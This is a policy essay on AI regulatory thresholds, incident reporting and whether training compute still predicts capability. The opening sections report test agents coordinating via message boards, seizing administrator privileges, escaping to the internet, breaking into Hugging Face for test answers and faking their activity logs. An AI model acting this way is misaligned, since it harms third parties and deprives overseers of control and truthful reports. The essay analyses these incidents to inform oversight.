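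The Center for AI Safety traces the trouble to May, when researchers failed to give one model a file it needed and it tried to ask other models for it. Agents in separate tests were soon leaving each other messages on a message board and helping each other finish the tests. On 4 July their changes to one system caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator privileges. It revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training. It also removed the message board, but the agents made another within days.

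They then exploited an unknown flaw in the package service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

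At the hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He meant the threshold for an incident, which does not depend on the size of the model. Outside analysts had estimated by October 2025 that OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the company was already a frontier developer. The hack fell below the incident threshold because there were no reports of injuries or of damage close to $1 billion.

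KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the Act's exclusion covers only deception in evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that a METR investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

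OpenAI may therefore have owed the state a report after all, if the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act gives no way to measure that increase, and METR's findings came out after the hearing. A company that would rather not report can easily decide that the risk hasn't increased enough.

The July outage also shows why the deadline matters. If a law had made that outage reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and too late to prevent any of it. Even the earlier report would have helped only if officials had understood it and acted quickly.

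### Rewriting the definition

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The company's proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

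The word "could" changes the definition so that an attempted break-in would count even if it did no damage. The definition would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would leave out the 4 July outage, which affected only OpenAI's own systems and was the clearest warning that something was wrong. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, an incident Reuters later uncovered. The definition might leave that out too, because taking over a website doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

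State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident supports this, since it included a model acting without a user's request if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition could also have covered the outage, although OpenAI might have disputed how much the risk had increased.

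A broader definition also means more reports for officials to read. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Ziosi and co-authors list how to sort incident information among the design choices California has to make, and they expect incidents to become more frequent.

On 18 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review its Government Operations Agency prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. The review recommends expanding incident reporting and requiring companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement followed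 what his office described as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

If regulators could order shutdowns, they could use incident reports to act against a model as well as to inform future laws. A company that reported an escape might have to contain the model at once, whatever its training compute or test scores, so it would also have a stronger reason not to report.

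### Missing reports and missing denominators

Most public counts of AI incidents come from the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from the public, usually based on press reports. Its editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and group news articles. It distinguishes incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly do so.

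Neither can include an event that no journalist has heard about. The German website incident was missing from the public record for months. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed old evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta then found similar cases of its own. KQED notes that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had no such incidents.

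Under-reporting can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Suppose one company has ten escapes in a year and detects nine, while another has 30 and detects six. If both report everything they detect, the first appears to have the bigger problem. A rule that imposed duties after eight reported escapes would apply only to the company with better monitoring.

Even a complete count of incidents doesn't give a rate, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of users or hours of use. Stanford's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If AI use overall grew at a similar rate, recorded incidents per user fell by nearly half. The actual rate may still have risen if newspapers stopped covering minor incidents.

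SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to include how much the company was using the model at the time, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate an incident rate. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Outsiders will learn even less, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Sidley's bill summary. From 2027, the state will publish a report on incidents, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so the public won't know which models were involved.

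### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In response, the United States set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

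This deals with much of the under-reporting, but reporting is still voluntary, so NASA warns users that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. To calculate rates, investigators divide the number of accidents, which operators must report immediately, by flight hours or departures. Many airlines also analyse data from flight recorders, which capture events such as unstable landings whether or not the pilot reports them.

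An AI regulator could copy this division of labour. Companies would report escapes and near misses confidentially, and separately report how many hours their agents had run. Five escapes in 10,000 hours of testing would be a thousand times the rate of five in ten million. Dean and Larsen's proposed database of computing jobs could provide a rough denominator in GPU-hours. Automatic logs could reveal escapes that staff had missed, as long as the agents couldn't alter the logs.

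Copying aviation's immunity for people who report incidents is harder. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and is now defending a lawsuit over it, which other companies will have noticed. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also to hide them. A compromise would keep the contents of a promptly filed report out of court while leaving victims free to sue over the harm using other evidence. But aviation's protection works partly because the person reporting is usually an individual pilot with a licence to lose. The AI equivalent might be an engineer who reports a near miss without the company's permission.

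### What a clean record can prove

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how strongly such a record supports the conclusion that the risk is low.

Suppose every model has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that models are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n model-years is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

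(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 30 model-years, such as 30 models in use for a year each, the upper limit is about 10% a year (9.5% before rounding). The true rate may be far lower, but we can't rule out a rate of about 10% from the record alone. At that rate, 30 models would cause about three catastrophes a year on average.

Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 model-years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. By then, the models in use would be very different from those that produced the record. Real models also aren't independent, since they share training methods and face the same attackers, so 30 model-years may provide less information than the formula assumes.

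Near misses are more common than catastrophes, but using them here doesn't lower the upper bound on the risk. Suppose the same 30 model-years included 20 escapes from test environments, none of which became a catastrophe. The escape rate is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67 a year. By the rule of three, up to 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, of escapes might lead to catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives the same 10% a year as before, because the 20s cancel out and leave 3 ÷ 30.

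Counting near misses therefore doesn't lower the limit by itself, but investigating them can. If investigators find that most escapes stopped because a second barrier held, and can test how reliable that barrier is, they gain information that wasn't in the clean record. It would also be informative, though not reassuring, to find that the escapes stopped only because the agents were looking for test answers and not for something more dangerous.

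### Limits on expected harm

Risk thresholds are for disasters too rare or too serious to regulate by counting. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. For instance, a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

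The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. A 10% chance of $50 million in damage and a 1-in-10,000 chance of $50 billion both have an expected harm of $5 million. Many people would want stricter rules for the second, since a society can absorb a $50 million loss far more easily. A law can allow for this by setting a separate maximum probability for each level of severity. Similarly, under American aviation guidance, any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

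Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes. Each link has a probability that analysts update as evidence arrives. Their case study is phishing, where criminals use fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

In a much simplified example with invented numbers, criminals send a million messages, 20% get past the filters, 2% of those fool the recipient, and a tenth of the people fooled lose $5,000 each. That makes 400 victims and $2 million in losses. If AI makes the messages convincing enough to fool 5% of recipients, losses rise to $5 million. If defenders also use AI, and only 10% of messages get past their filters, losses fall back to $2.5 million. A capability test would measure how convincing the messages are, but not the improvement in the filters.

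A real network would replace each of these figures with a range and combine results from benchmarks, expert attempts to break systems and records of past attacks. Incident reports would help even when there are too few to estimate a rate, because they can show which assumed steps are realistic.

The probabilities of the worst outcomes remain hard to check. Confirming from experience alone that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would take about 30,000 model-years without one. Until then, officials would depend on expert judgement, often that of a company that wants to release the model, and two honest teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

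Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to be the direct basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. In the long run they want regulators to set the acceptable level, since most of the people who would suffer the harm are outside the company.

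## The case for using different units for different jobs

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would set the limit as a level of risk but base most decisions on capability tests, so they give two units different jobs. Others would use all four units, and Bommasani and colleagues make the broadest case for this in their report to California's governor. They compare thresholds based on the developer, the model's cost, its properties and its impact on the public, and conclude that no single measure suits every purpose.

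In this scheme, revenue and headcount describe the developer, training compute and the price of a training run measure cost, and test results describe the model. For impact, Bommasani and colleagues suggest counting commercial users. This measures how many people depend on a model rather than how many it has hurt, so a threshold based on users can apply before anyone is harmed.

They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. Revenue or headcount makes sense for sparing startups, tests of dangerous abilities for preventing misuse, and the number of users for preventing large-scale disruption. Lawmakers should then check when each number becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can verify it. A rule about how developers handle training data, for example, can't depend on the number of users, because training is over before anyone uses the model.

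Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. Text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, and the amount does not reflect how people use a model after release. A model with a thousand users has the same training compute as an identical one with a hundred million. They would use compute at most as a first filter that is easy to apply, and they want lawmakers to be able to change the threshold and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

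### Deciding in stages

Many authors favour using compute or spending first, to decide which companies must report to officials, then capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and finally incidents to identify where the rules went wrong. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute as a way to pre-select models for capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as an initial measure, since better data and model design can raise capability without extra compute.

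Suppose that in January a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It notifies officials and tightens its security before the run starts. In June, tests show that the finished model can break into corporate networks, so the developer has to block requests for such attacks before releasing it. In November, criminals get around the block by splitting an attack into harmless-looking questions, and officials add that trick to the tests for the next model.

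*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because they can miss unknown dangers. It would instead use them to adjust the compute threshold over time. If models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations began to match those that once needed 10^26, officials could lower the threshold.

To notice such a change, officials would have to test some models below the threshold. If they tested only the models above it, they might find that some were harmless and that the threshold could rise, but they wouldn't find dangerous models below it. A staged system therefore needs money to test a sample of smaller models.

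Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of the incidents companies must report and widening it as the reports reveal gaps. California has repeatedly expanded its data breach law to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

The European Union has started to use incidents to question companies about their safeguards. After OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped containment, the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert officials to systemic risks, contributed questions for the two companies. Officials asked what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But officials can only ask about incidents they know of. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required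 OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

### Requiring both tests or either

A law that uses several units also has to specify how to combine them. Suppose officials must sort 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, using one test based on compute and one based on money. Each test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

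| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 100 | Harmless models covered, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 180 |
| Both tests required | 64 | 36 |
| Either test enough | 96 | 324 |

A rule that covers only models meeting both tests leaves out most harmless models, but also any dangerous model that either test misses. Covering models that meet either test leaves out few dangerous ones, but includes any harmless model that either test wrongly flags. Switching from "both" to "either" adds 32 dangerous models and 288 harmless ones, or nine harmless models for each dangerous one. That might be reasonable if developers only have to fill in a form, but too burdensome if they have to wait months for approval.

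In practice, different tests tend to make the same mistakes. A small company with a cheap distilled model would fall below both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If both tests missed the same 20 of 100 dangerous models, regulating every model that met either test would still catch only 80. A second test helps most when it catches models the first one misses, so a capability test adds more to a compute threshold than a training-cost test does, because training cost is mostly compute measured in dollars.

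The staged sequence applies a "both" rule to the later duties, because a model needs safeguards only if it crosses the compute threshold and then shows a dangerous ability.

### Five developers under five rules

The next table applies five rules to invented developers. A and B are established AI companies, and C is a laboratory with no product. D has fine-tuned an open model, and the model's total of 3 × 10^24 operations includes the original training. E is a retailer with a modest model of its own. The capability test checks for a dangerous ability that every model except E's has.

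| Rule | A: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue | B: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion | C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue | D: 3 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 million | E: 10^24 FLOP, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Over 10^25 FLOP and $500 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
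| Over $500 million revenue | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Dangerous ability in a test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

California uses the rule in the top row for its basic duties and the one below it for the fuller duties. B therefore owes nothing under SB 53, even though it has $5 billion in revenue and a model with the dangerous ability. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would cover B, but any rule that also requires revenue would still miss C. A law that applied to companies with either 10^25 operations or $500 million in revenue would cover C, but also the harmless retailer.

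Only the capability test covers D. It gets every case right because the example assumes that the test is perfect and that somebody has run it on all five models. In practice, officials are less likely to test a small company with a fine-tuned model than any other developer.

A staged law could require reports from any company that exceeds either 10^25 operations or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. That would cover A, B and C from the start, and tests would then show that all three need safeguards. It would not cover E unless E spent heavily on AI research. Covering D would take another measure, such as a programme for testing publicly available models or a rule that lets officials act after an incident.

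### Europe's seven criteria

The EU's AI Act can classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if the model is below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two routes to this classification, and either is enough. The first is for a model to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

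For that decision, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Three concern what went into the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which officials can also estimate from cost, time or energy use. Another two are the types of input and output the model handles and its test results, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The last two are its reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

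The annex gives these criteria no weights, and Recital 111 of the Act calls for an "overall assessment" of them. The Commission could therefore designate D's model because of its test results, even though training it took less than a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission could also consider E's model if the retailer offered it to 10,000 merchants who sell through the retailer's website, though reach alone might not be enough.

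Measuring a model's reach captures dangers that capability tests miss. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it and gives the example of bias. A slight bias in a program that ranks job applicants does limited damage at one employer, but at 10,000 employers it could shut the same people out of much of the job market. Reach is hard to measure for open models because people can download and run them without registering anywhere. Bommasani and colleagues note that even the developers of such models may not know how people use them.

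Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it for a specialised model, however dangerous. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though researchers disagree about how much such tools would help an attacker. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input, but the Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as ones that generate language, or turn text into images or video, and ESM3 generates proteins.

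Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download, at about 10^24 operations, well above the 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models. But the 6 × N × D estimate for its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version fails the compute condition as well as the language one.

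*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests "multiple sufficient thresholds" for deciding which systems to audit, with one based on general capabilities and others on particular risks. A biology threshold could then cover ESM3 regardless of its general capabilities. President Biden's executive order similarly set a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

### California's withdrawn ballot initiative

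The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, combined even more tests. It covered only "frontier AI companies", which had to meet three requirements. The company had to do substantial AI research in California, either by having its main research site there or by employing at least 100 people in the state on frontier AI. It also had to be large, and it had to develop or control a system above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set.

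To count as large, a company had to meet at least two of these six tests:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, with AI a substantial part of the business | Over $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | Over $1 billion |
| Yearly AI research and development spending | Over $500 million |
| Yearly revenue from AI-enabled products or services | Over $500 million |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP |
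| Employees working on AI worldwide | Over 500 |

The "two of six" rule is a compromise between requiring all six tests and requiring only one. If each test had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a small company, requiring only one would flag 47% of small companies, while requiring two would flag 11%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a company that has raised a lot of money usually also has a high valuation and a large research budget.

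C already meets the compute test, so it could qualify as large without any revenue if it had raised more than $1 billion. E might qualify through its AI staff and its sales of "AI-enabled" services, and then only the capability requirement could exclude it. At first, even that requirement might not have excluded it. Until the commission set its own threshold, a system would have met the requirement by passing professional exams in three of five fields, such as law, medicine and accounting, which even a retailer's chatbot might be able to do today.

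Oldham used an "either" rule for a different job: deciding when a covered company had to notify the commission of a change to its systems. Under the interim criteria, any one of several events required notice, such as gaining more than five million new Californian users within six months or improving by 20% on one of four named benchmarks. The benchmark trigger would have been useless for the best models, because a model that already scores 90% can improve by only 11%, even with a perfect score.

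The initiative never reached voters. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, the state cleared it on 5 February 2026 to start gathering the 546,651 valid signatures it needed. Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he blamed "threats and intimidation", mainly from OpenAI, which had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections to the technology industry. He also said he had never meant the initiative as a serious campaign. The withdrawal therefore isn't evidence about whether the definition would have worked.

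### Whether companies could follow a combined rule

Combined rules are harder to understand and predict. A startup can check its training plans against a threshold of 10^26 operations by multiplying a few numbers. Under Oldham's definition, it might also have to estimate its own market value, decide which products are "AI-enabled" and find out how its model would do in the commission's tests, and lawyers could dispute each of these.

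In Europe, a developer whose model falls below 10^25 operations has even less guidance, because nobody can calculate the result of an "overall assessment" in advance. The definitions don't help much either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Act's decision to define systemic risk separately from Article 51 as confusing, and argues that a model must both meet that definition and have high-impact capabilities.

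Enforcement is also harder. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may not comply, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York. A rule with several tests gives a company more ways to conclude that it is exempt, and checking those conclusions takes staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's new enforcement powers began in August 2026. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected Oldham's commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies it regulated.

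Defenders of combined rules can reply that most companies need only the simplest part. In Europe, the compute threshold settles most cases involving the largest models. A smaller developer doesn't have to work through Annex XIII, because the annex creates no duties for it until the Commission designates its model. Officials make the complicated judgement, and they can reserve it for the few models that look dangerous despite their modest size.

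Officials can also make a complicated rule more predictable. Oldham's commission would have had to publish its test methods, benchmarks and thresholds before applying them to any company, and review the capability threshold at least once a year. Companies newly covered by a change would have had 90 days to comply. If a company argued in court that the threshold gave no fair warning of which systems it covered, judges would have decided the question themselves instead of deferring to the commission. The commission would also have determined each year which companies the law covered, so companies couldn't have exempted themselves.

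These protections answer much of the objection if the regulator has enough skilled staff to provide them. A state without such a regulator is probably better off with a compute threshold and a revenue test that companies can apply themselves, even though they miss developers like D. Publishing every detail of a capability test would also help developers train their models to stay just below the threshold. A regulator could publish the method, sample questions and the threshold, but keep the questions it uses secret, as examiners do.

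## Does training compute still predict what a model can do?

A compute threshold suits a state with few experts only if training compute remains a fair guide to a model's abilities. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). This is strong evidence that training compute has become a worse guide. Those models don't qualify as frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

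### Why the link held

In 2020 McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish the link by leading a study of how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and training compute. Loss falls along a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Developers can therefore use small training runs to forecast the loss of a large one.

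In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

Loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is error that training cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers that to about 1.86. This small drop is 29% of the remaining error that training can remove. Later researchers have fitted somewhat different constants to the same kind of curve.

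The law also needs loss to predict abilities, because a low loss harms nobody by itself. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) tested how well compute predicts abilities, using 11 model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Owen used smaller models to forecast scores at ten times the compute. The forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Compute was therefore a decent guide to general ability but a poor one to any particular skill, such as planning a cyberattack.

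Compute can also correlate strongly with performance across all models but weakly among those near the threshold. Suppose that differences in method typically make a model perform as if it had twice or half its actual compute. Among models whose compute typically varies by a factor of 30, the correlation would be about 0.98. Among frontier models whose compute typically varies by a factor of two, it would be about 0.71. The correlation is lower in the second group because compute varies less while methods vary just as much. A legal threshold has to separate models with fairly similar compute, and compute predicts performance least well among such models.

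### Better algorithms

A better design, cleaner data or a more efficient training procedure lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers account for this gain with effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the improvement in efficiency. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations and its methods are four times as efficient as a rival's, it has the equivalent of 2 × 10^26. Its model would outperform one the rival trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, though only the rival's would cross California's threshold.

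The standard historical estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The paper fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results on standard text datasets from that period. The law allowed parameters and data to become more productive over time, which separated the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

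If that rate applied to an ability that first needed 10^26 operations, the ability would need 10^25 after 27 months, because a tenfold drop takes 3.32 halvings. The table also shows results for a 12-month halving time and for the two ends of the interval.

| Halving time | Months until 10^25 is enough | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 27 | 4 × 10^24 |
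| 12 months | 40 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 47 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The table assumes that better methods help everyone equally, which later research contradicts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from the same period on small models. Together with other improvements from the literature, these made training less than 100 times more efficient, compared with an estimated 22,000 times for the field as a whole. Much of the gap came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

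*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the idea with invented numbers. Splitting a model into specialised parts might make training only 1.1 times as efficient as before at 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. A university laboratory would then catch up more slowly than the table suggests, while a company just below a legal threshold would get most of the benefit. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens a threshold of 10^26 operations mainly by helping well-funded developers below it.

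Progress may also have sped up since 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress again in 2025, using a wider range of benchmarks, and got estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

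That doesn't mean algorithms improved seven times faster. OpenAI may also have used more compute, or training data that was more like the test, which was drawn from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the graph's shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the company admits it had little test data. The eight-month figure still shows how erosion works, but it is an old estimate to write into a law.

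### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Better algorithms make it harder to predict a model's pretraining loss from its training compute. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to predict ability from that loss, because it improves the model after pretraining, and pretraining loss can't reflect that improvement.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's. The table shows four OpenAI models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

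| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four models, yet it scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

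The whole industry made this change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

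Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if pretraining had reached its limit while abilities kept improving, a training compute threshold like Europe's would miss the new source of progress. Leading models already used about 15 trillion tokens, out of a world stock estimated at 300 trillion, and companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. The concern about missing new sources of progress has held up better than the concern that pretraining had reached its limit, since OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

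Reinforcement learning uses compute, and regulators can count it. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. When the two amounts are equal, counting both gives twice the total of counting pretraining alone. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability, or far less, than one used for pretraining, so models with equal totals are not necessarily similar anymore.

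### Inference compute

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers. It might reason for longer, write 50 answers and choose the best, or try a program, read the error message and try again. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared several such techniques. Roughly speaking, a developer could match a model with ten times the training compute by using ten to 100 times more compute on each answer.

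The extra compute a model uses to answer a question is tiny next to the compute used to train it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, and a thousand attempts at one problem take 2 × 10^18. That is less than a millionth of a training run of 10^25 operations, and an attacker could easily pay for that much compute.

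It is hard to say how much of the recent progress came from this source because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months. Progress sped up on three of the paper's four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which fits the idea that some of the gains depend on giving models more attempts and outside tools. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against attributing most of the gains to ever-higher spending on each answer.

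### Distilled and specialised models

Distillation can pass an ability to a small model with very little compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most written with its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained to reason at length, solved 9.3%.

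If each example had 5,000 tokens and the student model was trained on them all twice, this additional training took 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^20. That is less than a thousandth of what the student's original training would have taken at 15 trillion tokens. The student still didn't match GPT-4o in general, but it gained one ability that its training compute gave no reason to expect, and that kind of surprise matters for safety.

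Specialised models also weaken the link between compute and capability, because all their training goes into one subject instead of being spread over everything from poetry to tax law. Even the largest version of ESM3, a biology model, seems to have used only a hundredth of the compute in California's threshold. Separate thresholds like the one for biology in President Biden's order can deal with this, but only for subjects that legislators have thought of.

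### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to IT之家, he concludes that regulation should consider not only the size of a single training run but also what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He also concludes that progress could accelerate even if training runs barely grow, because AI now does more of the work on algorithms. A policy that slowed the growth of training runs might therefore do little to slow the growth of capabilities.

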